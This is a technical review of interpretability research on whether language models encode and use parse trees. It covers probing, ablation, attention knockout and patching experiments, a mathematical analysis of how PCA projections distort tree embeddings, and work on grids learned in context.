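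The model may still use this structure even if it originates in word counts. When Sakata and colleagues edited the direction for a parent concept, Llama 3.1 8B often changed its answer. They made these edits at every layer but derived the directions from middle layers, where Nava and Wyart found a much weaker co-occurrence pattern in two smaller models. The directions that affect answers may therefore reflect simple word counts less than the unembeddings do.

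## Whether the model uses the tree it encodes

A probe can find a tree that the rest of the model does not use, so researchers test whether the model uses the tree by changing its activations or attention while it runs and checking whether its output changes.

### Ablation, knockout and patching

Ablation deletes part of an activation. If P is the projection onto the subspace that a probe found, the researcher replaces each activation h with

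h′ = h − Ph

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If accuracy drops, the model probably needed something in that subspace. But deleting any part of an activation can do damage, so the researcher also deletes other subspaces of the same size, often random ones, for comparison.

Attention knockout removes a single link between two tokens. Before the softmax turns match scores into weights, the researcher sets the score for that link to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. For example, if three links have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, removing the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

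Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". A researcher runs the model on the singular phrase but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the plural phrase. If the prediction changes to "are", that activation carries enough information about the subject to determine the verb. Ablation and knockout test whether part of the model's computation is necessary for a prediction, while patching tests whether it is sufficient.

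A researcher can also patch just a subspace. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) does this with a method that learns which subspace to copy. It studies phrases from which it is hard to move a word to form a question. Because the search is flexible, it might find a subspace that changes the output even if the model does not normally use it that way. The study therefore trains a control on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped.

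### Rewriting a parse

Some early experiments tried to replace one parse with another rather than delete the parse. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, gave BERT ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Were" fits if the boy and the dog were both falling, and "was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause. They trained syntactic probes on BERT's activations, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until a probe's output matched the parse they wanted.

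Edits toward the plural parse with distance probes made plural verbs more likely. Nonlinear versions of the probe worked better than the linear one. Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect, although these probes also predicted syntax well. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, none of the probes had a consistent effect.

That could mean that the question-answering model ignored syntax, but *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation. A model may store the same information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, editing the probe's copy will not change the output.

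To look for such copies, they split BERT's 768-dimensional activations in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the tree. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole activation contained only 2.7, so the two halves shared much of their information. They then trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the activation at each training step, so that the probe learns to use every copy.

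Edits made with these probes clearly affected the question-answering model. Moving its activations towards the correct parse even improved its answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" But in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits never shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percentage point.

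In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) edited unfinished parses in GPT-2. After "Even though the band left the party", the party could be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". The researchers represented the unfinished parse as a stack of partial trees and trained probes to predict the parser's next step, which is either to join the top two trees or move on to the next word.

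Edits made with one probe, a small neural network, changed GPT-2's continuations as expected. In layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, these edits made continuations with "the party" as a subject about eight times as likely on average. Edits made with another probe, which used the distances and depths of the structural probe, did not have the expected effect. GPT-2 may therefore use information about the parse in a form other than tree distance. Eisape and colleagues caution that even the successful effects were small in absolute terms.

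*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) used sparse autoencoders rather than a probe for the whole parse. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, some features were active on subjects, others on objects and others at the ends of clauses. Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model usually prefers a comma to "was" as the next token, which fits reading "the bill" as the object of "signed". Switching the subject features on and the object features off, and moving the end-of-clause features to the verb, reversed this preference. Switching the same number of random features had no effect.

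The larger Gemma 2 model also had syntactic features that affected its next-word predictions, but it hardly used them to answer questions about the same sentences. The features that mattered for the two tasks overlapped by at most 0.2%, and changing the syntactic features had little effect on the answers. A model can therefore use syntactic structure for one task but hardly use it for another.

### Walking through small trees

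Dawes and colleagues tested whether language models use a tree when a task requires one, by asking them for paths between the nodes of small binary trees. Among the reasoning models, the share of fully correct answers rose from 23% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 89% for the one with 14 billion. The distance probe also became more accurate, with its mean squared error falling from 1.23 to 0.40. Within each model size, the probe was also more accurate on problems that the model solved.

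Only the distance probe generalized well to deeper trees. The researchers suggest this is because distance depends only on the relative positions of two nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root.

In the ablation test on the 14-billion-parameter model, they deleted five dimensions for distance and one for depth at layer 31. The table compares this with deleting other parts of the activations:

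| Part deleted instead | Loss of accuracy | Change in output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Six largest principal components of the reasoning text | about the same | smaller |
| Six largest principal components of the tree-node tokens | somewhat larger | larger |
| Everything | complete | smaller |

They also compared the result with deleting six random dimensions, which they considered the easiest baseline to beat. It is a weak baseline here because the probes used only the ten largest principal components, which contain most of the variance, while six random directions among several thousand contain almost none. Deleting the probe's six dimensions could do more damage simply because it removes more of the activation. Deleting six random directions within the ten components would be a fairer comparison.

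When Dawes and colleagues increased the number of components from 10 to 50, the correlation between predicted and true distances rose substantially, but deleting the subspace changed the output much less. They think larger subspaces mix relevant structure with noise, and they kept 10 components as a compromise. But the effect of the deletion may depend more on how much variance it removes than on how much of the tree it removes.

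The evidence from more natural tasks is weaker. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, another language model judged which earlier steps each step in an answer depended on. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Deleting the distance subspace made the model lose 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 2.7% for a random subspace, a difference of only about ten answers. In a chat model of the same size, the losses were 34% and 6%. The researchers attribute this larger effect to more fragile computation rather than a stronger representation of hierarchy.

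The reasoning model originally got 33 of 82 questions about nodes' common ancestors right on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. After the probe's subspace was deleted, the model still got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after a random deletion. It also got 16 questions right that it had originally got wrong, so its total was still 33. The deletion clearly affected the model's answers but did not make it worse at the task overall.

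### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), three of the four researchers on the path-finding study, got a different result with a simpler task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ { } ] )". To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The main language had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and at most about 138,000 parameters.

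Probes could decode both depth (the number of open brackets) and tree distance, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35. Yet deleting the depth direction caused no loss of accuracy in four harder versions of the language. For distance, the researchers deleted subspaces of various sizes from 64-dimensional activations. They measured long-distance accuracy, which covers closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. The table shows how much it fell, where 1 would be a fall from 100% to zero:

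| Dimensions deleted | Distance probe's subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Deleting up to eight dimensions had almost no effect when they came from the probe's subspace, but did serious damage when they were chosen at random. Larger deletions did damage in both cases, though the results for the probe's subspace varied widely.

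Attention knockout gave a very different result. In the second layer, about 98% to 99% of each closing bracket's attention went to the matching opening bracket. In the harder languages, masking that one link cut long-distance accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random link.

The researchers then used patching to find when the model retrieves the match. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing bracket, then restored activations from the original run at the position where it makes that choice. Restoring them before the second layer's attention did not help, but restoring them afterwards always corrected the answer. The later success was guaranteed because the remaining steps depend only on the restored activation, but the earlier failure shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

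Sharma and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Masking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer also contributed, so they had to mask the link in both layers to have the same effect. These results support the finding about attention, but the researchers did not delete decoded directions in this task.

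### Why the two studies differ

The tasks are one likely reason. A transformer can close a bracket by retrieving a single earlier token, without having to output the depth or any distance, while finding a path requires several steps through the tree. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval tasks may favour a single attention link over computation spread across the model. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), where models transformed the syntax of sentences, feedforward blocks accounted for 65% of the measured causal contribution and attention for 35%.

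The difference in size also affects the controls. The path-finding model has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the bracket models. Deleting eight random dimensions from a 64-dimensional bracket model removes an eighth of the space, which is likely to include something important, whereas six random dimensions are a tiny fraction of the larger model's space. Deleting the probe's subspace was therefore compared with a much more damaging control in the bracket study.

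The layer at which the directions are deleted may also matter. The bracket probes read the output of the final layer, after all the attention steps. If the researchers deleted the directions there, as their description suggests, the deletion came too late to affect which bracket the model attended to. In the path-finding study, many layers still ran after the deletion.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Attention compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token it might attend to, and both are computed from the activations. Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys in the second layer. Removing eight dimensions reduced the attention weight on the matching bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. So these directions help the model attend to the matching bracket, even though deleting a few of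 them from the residual stream hardly affects its answers.

Ablation can also miss information that a model certainly uses. When the researchers deleted the residual-stream direction for the type of the most recent open bracket, accuracy fell much less than after the attention knockout. But that type has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output, so the deletion must have left a usable copy behind. Tucker and colleagues had found the same problem in BERT. The bracket study shows that a decoded subspace can be unnecessary at the point where it was deleted, but not that the model never uses depth or distance.

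### What a single component can show

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly nested brackets even if its second layer gives every earlier token equal weight. The strong effect of masking one link therefore does not mean that every transformer handles brackets in this way.

This works because matching brackets can cancel out. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth. For the string "( [ ] {", the second layer adds these vectors:

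- "(" at depth 1
- "[" at depth 2
- the negative of the "[" vector, for "]"
- "{" at depth 2

The second and third vectors cancel, which leaves "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. A feedforward network can read from the sum that "{" is the deepest open bracket, so the next closing bracket must be "}". The model has all the nesting information it needs, but its attention pattern shows none of it.

In such a network, masking the link to "{" would cause an error, but masking the link to "[" might cause one too, because nothing would then cancel "]". Masking a chosen link therefore needs to be compared with masking random links, as in the bracket study.

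Attention patterns also varied greatly in practice. Wen and colleagues trained the same two-layer design from 40 random starting points and measured how much the attention patterns differed on one string. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns, although all the models were at least 97% accurate. Sharma and colleagues trained extra bracket models, one of which used its first layer instead of its second to find the matching bracket.

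A clear pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a transformer to copy its input, and its attention seemed to focus only on closing brackets. That pattern doesn't show how the model copies an opening bracket, which it can do without attention because each token is already in its own residual stream. They also proved that two transformers can share any one weight matrix and still compute different functions.

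Some newer experiments therefore edit a structure across many activations at once. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does this in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It approximates the model's activations with tensor product representations, which combine a vector for each symbol with a vector for its role in the structure and sum the results. In this approximation, a token's activation also contains information about all the tokens before it, so changing one symbol can involve editing the activations of later tokens.

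Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks, GPT-OSS's output changed as predicted 90% of the time on average, and 98% of the time for edits that swapped two numbers in an arithmetic expression. The model therefore responds to changes in the parts of a structure and their arrangement. The edits did not test whether it uses tree distances like those the structural probe measures.

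## What a two-dimensional linear projection does to a tree

A two-dimensional plot of a model's activations would lose most of a parse tree even if the model stored the tree perfectly, as a Pythagorean embedding with no noise and nothing else in the same dimensions. In this ideal case, the loss depends only on the tree's shape and the choice of plane, so we can calculate it without running a model.

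### How much of each edge survives

A PCA plot is an orthogonal projection of the points onto a plane. In a Pythagorean embedding, the n − 1 edges of a tree with n nodes all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

Let p and q be two perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane. The shadow of an edge e has squared length

(e · p)² + (e · q)²

Now add this up over all the edges. The numbers e · p are the coordinates of p measured along the edges, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up to the squared length of p, which is 1. The same is true of q. The squared lengths of all the shadows therefore add up to 2, whichever plane one chooses, and the average edge keeps

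2 / (n − 1)

of its squared length. If the plane tilts out of the space that the edges span, the edges keep even less.

A 20-word sentence has 19 edges, so the average edge keeps 10.5% of its squared length, or about a third of its length. A plane can show two edges at full length, but then the other 17 shrink to points.

The projection can shorten different edges by very different amounts, and enlarging the plot cannot correct this. The distance between two nodes several edges apart also depends on how the projected edges between them combine. These can line up and preserve most of the distance, or cancel and put the two nodes in the same place. PCA favours planes in which the projected edges along long paths line up.

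### A tree as an electrical circuit

We can find which plane PCA chooses by treating every edge of the tree as a one-ohm resistor. The resistance between two nodes then equals their tree distance, because current has only one route between them and resistances in series add. This equality does not hold for networks with loops. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) notes that resistance distance falls when there are many short routes between two points.

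This view helps because the geometry of resistance is well understood. *Effective resistance is more than distance* (Devriendt, 2020) reviews a result that Miroslav Fiedler found in geometry and Sharpe and Moore found independently in circuit theory. The nodes of any connected network can be placed in space so that the squared distance between any two equals the resistance between them. For a tree, this placement is the Pythagorean embedding.

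The calculation uses a table called the graph Laplacian, L. Each diagonal entry is a node's number of neighbours. The other entries are −1 for two nodes joined by an edge and 0 for all other pairs. The dependency tree of "the cat hears mice" is the chain the–cat–hears–mice, so its Laplacian is

```
          the   cat  hears  mice
the        1    −1     0     0
cat       −1     2    −1     0
hears      0    −1     2    −1
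mice       0     0    −1     1
```

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per node, that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. One eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number. The pseudo-inverse L† has the same eigenvectors, but with 1/λ in place of each λ other than 0. The resistance between nodes i and j is

L†ᵢᵢ + L†ⱼⱼ − 2L†ᵢⱼ

The squared distance between points i and j has the same form, Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, where G is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between points whose mean is at the origin. In a Pythagorean embedding, this squared distance equals the corresponding expression in L† for every pair. The rows of both matrices also sum to 0, so G = L†. *Algorithmic techniques for finding resistance distances on structured graphs* (2021) gives the same relation for networks in general.

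The principal components follow directly from G. Sharma, Horaud and Mateus (2021), in *3D Shape Registration Using Spectral Graph Embedding and Probabilistic Matching*, used this fact to match three-dimensional shapes. They prove that the components are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, and that the variance along component k is 1/(nλₖ). With the nonzero eigenvalues in increasing order, the first two components therefore hold this share of the variance:

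(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂) / (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₙ₋₁)

Small eigenvalues matter most because their components spread the nodes farthest apart. Along any single axis, the squared lengths of the projected edges add up to 1. Along component k, this total also equals λₖ times the sum of the nodes' squared positions, so that sum is 1/λₖ. Components with small eigenvalues spread the nodes farther with the same total squared edge length because successive edges on long paths point the same way. PCA therefore preserves long distances at the expense of short ones.

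Devriendt and Van Mieghem (2018), in *The Simplex Geometry of Graphs*, work out the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the four-node chain. The eigenvalues are 0.586, 2 and 3.414, so the three components hold 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance. Dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the positions of the words:

| Word | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
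| the | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| cat | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| hears | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| mice | −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A plot of the first two components omits the last column. It keeps 97% of the squared distance between "the" and "mice", which are three edges apart, but only 50% of the squared distance between "cat" and "hears", which share an edge. It keeps 75% for each of the other two edges. The fractions for the three edges must add up to 2.

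### A star, a binary tree and a chain

The same formula gives these results for larger trees:

| Tree | Nodes | Component 1 | Component 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre with ten leaves | 11 | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Binary tree, depth 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Binary tree, depth 2 | 7 | 54% | 15% | 69% |
| Binary tree, depth 3 | 15 | 42% | 15% | 57% |
| Binary tree, depth 4 | 31 | 33% | 14% | 47% |
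| Chain | 15 | 61% | 15% | 77% |

The star is the easiest tree to check by hand. If one leaf has the value 1, another has −1 and every other node has 0, the Laplacian maps this vector to itself, so its eigenvalue is 1. With ten leaves, there are nine independent contrasts of this kind. The remaining component contrasts the centre with all the leaves and has eigenvalue 11. The reciprocals of these eigenvalues sum to 9 + 1/11 = 9.09, so any two of the nine equal components account for 2/9.09, or 22%, of the total.

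Because these nine components are tied, any pair of them is an equally valid result of PCA. One valid plot is a wheel with ten evenly spaced leaves. Another puts four leaves at the ends of a cross and the other six exactly at the centre. Both plots capture 22% of the variance. All the leaves are the same distance apart in the tree, but even in the wheel, opposite leaves are more than three times as far apart as neighbouring ones.

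In a binary tree, the first component separates the two branches below the root. The next two are tied, and each separates the branches below one of the root's children. Nava and Wyart found the same coarse-to-fine order in word vectors.

A plot has room for only one of the two tied components, or for a mixture of them. These are the positions for the tree of depth 3, first when the second axis shows only the left-hand split and then when it mixes the two splits equally:

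| Nodes | First axis | Second axis, left split only | Second axis, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left child | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Two left grandchildren | −0.84 | ±0.63 | ±0.44 |
| Four left leaves | −0.93 | ±0.86 | ±0.61 |
| Right child | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Two right grandchildren | 0.84 | 0 | ±0.44 |
| Four right leaves | 0.93 | 0 | ±0.61 |

In the first picture, the right half of the tree looks like an unbranched stalk, and its four leaves all lie on one point. In the second, both halves branch, and there is no reason in the tree's structure to prefer one picture over the other.

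Both versions place each leaf exactly on top of its sibling, so the eight leaves occupy at most four points. The plot therefore shows a leaf closer to its sibling than to its parent, although the sibling is two edges away and the parent is one. The outer edges also shrink more than the inner ones. In the equal mixture, an edge at the root keeps 58% of its length, compared with 19% for an edge to a leaf.

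Sibling leaves do not separate until at least the fourth component. Components 4 to 8 are tied at 4% of the variance each, so someone looking for a sharp drop after the first few components might discard them as noise. Sharma, Horaud and Mateus suggest keeping enough components to account for about 95% of the variance, which for this tree means 10 of the 14.

The share in the first two components keeps falling as the tree grows. At depth 10, with 2,047 nodes, it is about 19%.

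The projection keeps much more of the variance for the chain of 15 nodes, 77%, but it still loses most of the local structure. The two ends of the chain keep 86% of their squared distance, while the average edge keeps only 14%. The positions along component k follow a cosine wave with k half-cycles from one end of the chain to the other. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot of the first two components is a smooth parabola. In the original space, the chain makes a right-angled turn at every node, but none of these turns is visible in the plot.

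A plot can therefore capture a high share of the variance and still show local structure poorly. The variance comes from the distances between all pairs of nodes, and in a long chain most pairs are far apart.

### Why random walks look purposeful

A random walk takes a new random step each time. In a space with many dimensions, these steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the walk is close to a Pythagorean embedding of a chain. It should therefore give the same smooth curve under PCA, even though it has no preferred direction.

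Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that it does. Researchers often plot how a network's weights change during training by applying PCA to the weights at successive steps, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know what such a plot would show if the changes were random. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k holds

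6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, or 76% together, almost the same as for the 15-node chain. (Their text puts the total at about 80%, but the formula gives 76%.) When they simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plots of various pairs of components closely matched the predicted curves. These are Lissajous curves, the shapes that two cosine waves trace when one controls the horizontal position and the other the vertical.

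The walk moves steadily from one side to the other on the first axis, and moves away and then comes back on the second. A viewer could easily read this as one quantity progressing steadily and another reversing halfway through. In two real training runs, of a linear image classifier and a much larger image network, the variances resembled those of a random walk with constant drift.

The same caution applies to the residual stream. If each layer added an unrelated vector of similar size, a plot of one token's activations from the first layer to the last would trace this arc.

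Smooth curves also appear across the positions in a text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over many texts and plotted every pair of the first six components. All 15 plots showed a clear pattern. The pattern reflects something real, because GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and earlier work found that these vectors form a kind of helix. In LLaMA, which encodes position differently, the pattern disappeared in the later components. But a random walk would also give a smooth curve in every pair of its leading components, so such curves mainly show that neighbouring positions have similar vectors and do not alone establish a helix or any other shape.

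### A tree among other features

So far, the activations have encoded only the tree. Real activations also encode other features, which may take up the two axes of a PCA plot.

In the binary tree of depth 3, with edges of length 1, the root split has a variance of 10.33/15, or about 0.69. If the activations also encode an unrelated yes-or-no property in a direction perpendicular to the tree, and its two groups are equally large and 2 units apart, that property has a variance of 1. The first axis would then show the property, and the second would show the root split. With two such properties, the plot would show nothing of the tree.

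A few unusual activations can have the same effect. Ning and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token has a far longer activation than the others. They often left it out of their plots because it can hide the structure of the rest. When they plotted several layers together, they also scaled all the activations to the same length, because the longer activations of the later layers would otherwise have dominated the plot.

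A tree that is easy to see in a plot of one sentence may be hard to see in a plot of many. If each sentence used its own random directions for its edges, as in a random branch embedding, the variance from thousands of trees would spread almost evenly over the whole space. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, any two axes would then hold about 0.2% of the variance. The structural probe's success with a single matrix suggests that BERT's directions are more consistent across sentences than this.

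### A fitted map can draw anything

PCA chooses its axes without using the tree's structure, so a researcher might instead fit a linear map that draws the tree as clearly as possible. This always works for a single tree because, as Devriendt explains, the points form a simplex. They are therefore affinely independent, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. With the root at the origin, the edges are linearly independent vectors, so the researcher can choose a map that draws each edge with any direction and length.

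Take the earlier embedding of "the cat often hears mice", with "hears" at the origin, "cat", "often" and "mice" one unit along the first three axes, and "the" at (1, 0, 0, 1). If the coordinates are c₁ to c₄, the following map draws the tree as a textbook would:

horizontal position = −c₁ + c₃
vertical position = −c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − c₄

The verb is at the top, at (0, 0). Its three dependents are in a row below it, at (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1), and "the" is directly below "cat", at (−1, −2).

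A small change to the map, with the same activations, produces an equally tidy picture of the wrong tree. Adding 2c₄ to the horizontal position moves "the" to (1, −2), directly below "mice".

This freedom does not depend on the vectors containing a tree, because random points in a large space are also almost always affinely independent. In 1,024 dimensions, a linear map followed by a shift can put up to 1,025 such points anywhere on the page. It can therefore perfectly draw the trees of about 50 sentences of 20 words each from vectors that contain no syntax.

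A clean picture from a fitted map proves very little if it shows the sentences used to fit the map. It becomes evidence when the map also works on new sentences and the same procedure fails with shuffled trees or vectors from an untrained model.

Dawes and colleagues took several such precautions. They compared their probes with a shuffled baseline and tested them on the held-out half of the examples. They also refitted the probes on five separate subsets of the training examples and found very similar subspaces each time, which would be unlikely if the probes had memorized their examples. Keeping only ten principal components reduced the probes' accuracy somewhat but also made memorization harder, because a linear map from ten dimensions, even with a shift, can send at most 11 points to arbitrary positions.

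### BERT's parse trees beside ideal ones

Coenen and colleagues took activations from layer 16 of BERT-large for sentences from the Penn Treebank, multiplied them by the fitted matrix of a structural probe, and plotted the first two principal components of the result. The probe removes much of the variance unrelated to syntax, so these components are more likely to show the tree. They also tried two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, but found the plots harder to interpret.

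They then drew lines between words that share an edge in the true tree, and coloured each line by how far its length differed from the correct tree distance. They also drew dotted lines between unrelated words that were much closer than expected before PCA. A viewer can therefore notice some of the errors that the projection would otherwise hide. But the lines come from the treebank, not from BERT, and without them the plot would show only scattered words.

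For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", Coenen and colleagues plotted four versions of the tree side by side:

- BERT's activations after the probe
- an exact Pythagorean embedding
- a random branch embedding, in which each edge is a random vector
- a completely random embedding, in which the positions of the words have nothing to do with the tree

They report that BERT's version looks clearly similar to the two idealized ones. The exact embedding is a useful comparison because it shows what PCA does to a perfect tree. A viewer who expected a textbook diagram might wrongly blame BERT for distortions caused by the projection.

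This sentence is an unusually easy test, however. In the annotation scheme that Coenen and colleagues used, its dependency tree without the full stop is an unbranched chain, the–field–has–reserves–of–barrels–million–21. In an exact embedding of an eight-node chain, the first two principal components hold 79% of the variance, and the points projected onto them form a parabola. The random branch embedding of a chain is a random walk, so it gives roughly the same curve. In the completely random version, the eight points are all about equally far apart, and two components hold only about 29% of the variance.

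The comparison suggests that BERT's transformed activations change step by step along the chain, as they should, but it cannot show whether they keep separate branches apart. The probe's training also affects the plot, and the random embedding does not control for that. A stronger control would fit a structural probe to an untrained network and plot its output for the same sentence. Such a probe recovered 59.8% of the edges in Hewitt and Manning's experiment, so its plots might also look fairly tree-like.

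Measurements made before PCA are more informative than the plots. Coenen and colleagues averaged the squared distance between linked words for each type of relation. In an exact embedding every average would be 1, but they ranged from about 1.2, for relations such as verb particles, to about 2.5, for relations such as passive auxiliaries. The researchers suggest that BERT may represent something quantitative about relations that an ordinary dependency tree leaves out. In a plot, these differences would be hard to distinguish from the uneven shrinking that PCA causes even when the tree is embedded exactly.

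### Linearity, PCA or the number of dimensions

A fitted linear map can draw a single tree in any layout, but linearity becomes an obstacle when the same map must be used for many sentences. The map always draws a given direction in the activations as the same arrow, and the model may need many directions. Hewitt and Manning's probe needed at least 64 dimensions to reach its full accuracy. If edges spread evenly over 64 dimensions, a fixed plane keeps on average 2/64, or about 3%, of their squared length. Enlarging the plot does not help, because it also enlarges everything else that falls on the plane. A nonlinear display can draw every edge at full length by arranging each tree separately.

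PCA causes the coinciding sibling leaves, the branches that look like stalks and the arbitrary mixtures of tied splits. If unrelated features vary more than the tree, both PCA axes show those features instead. Other two-dimensional linear projections avoid these errors. For example, projecting onto a random plane almost never puts two nodes on exactly the same point, and on average it shrinks short and long paths by the same factor.

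But a random plane is too noisy to be useful, because it has only two dimensions. When one projects a tree from a large space onto k random axes, the squared distance between two nodes varies from one projection to another by about

√(2/k)

of its average. With 64 axes, this is 18%. With two, it is 100%, so two nodes that are six edges apart will appear closer together than the ends of an unrelated edge about one time in seven.

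Too few dimensions also cause the crowding in the star, and no choice of axes can prevent it. Nonlinear drawings have the same problem, since some trees with n nodes cannot be drawn in the plane with distortion below order √n.

Adding a third axis to a PCA plot helps with only some of these problems. For the binary tree of depth 3, it raises the share of variance captured from 57% to 73% and shows both of the tied splits, so neither half of the tree looks like a stalk. But each leaf still lies exactly on top of its sibling.

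## Where flat plots work, and displays that suit trees better

A flat linear plot can show some structures almost perfectly. Two well-known examples from transformers are a grid of words that a model learned from its prompt and a triangle filled with a model's estimates about a hidden process. Both plots work because two numbers can locate any point in the structure, which is rarely true of a tree.

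### A grid learned from a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They listed the words visited by a random walk between neighbours and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning a grid. They then averaged each word's recent activations and applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the list got longer, the grid appeared in a plot of the first two components. When they arranged words in a ring instead, the plot showed a circle.

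The researchers explain this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbours i and j

They prove that if the activations minimize this energy without collapsing together, the first two principal components are the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvectors for a tree gave its best plane, but they put sibling leaves on the same spot. On a grid, one eigenvector varies only from column to column and the other only from row to row. Up to scale, each gives the four columns or rows the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so every word has its own place. The two components are tied, but mixing them only rotates the grid, whereas mixing tied splits in a tree creates false groupings.

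The share of variance does not explain the difference. If the squared distances between the words matched the grid's resistance distances, the first two components would hold only 43% of the variance, compared with 57% for a 15-node binary tree.

A plot of the first two components can still leave out a ring. Park, Lee and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two components showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

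### Induction and neighbour mixing

The grid suggests that the model builds a map and uses it to choose the next word. The 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, can solve the task because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours.

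Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which copy information about each word into the activation of the next. The experiment switched off heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words:

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid next word | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
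| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The third row shows that the model can do badly at the task even when the grid remains. The post attributes the grid to the previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. To test this, it takes 16 random vectors, whose PCA plot has no structure, and adds to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this one step, PCA shows a clear grid.

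For example, if ten words in a ring start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the first two components hold 22% of the variance. Mixing raises that share to 60%, because it strengthens patterns that change slowly around the ring and cancels those that alternate from word to word. The same step would not separate sibling leaves in a plot of a binary tree's first two components, because it strengthens the contrasts between large branches but leaves the contrast between two siblings unchanged.

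One step of mixing is too simple to be the whole explanation. Real attention heads transform the vectors they copy, and they work from the start of the text, whereas the grid takes many words to appear. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove that repeated averaging over many layers leads to the same smooth patterns. Their proof takes the attention pattern as given, and they report that their assumptions about it account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

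Copying word pairs cannot explain every result either. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid produced one of four words at random, and the model saw only those words. It learned to favour words from neighbouring places, and the researchers report that it did so even for word pairs that had not occurred in the prompt.

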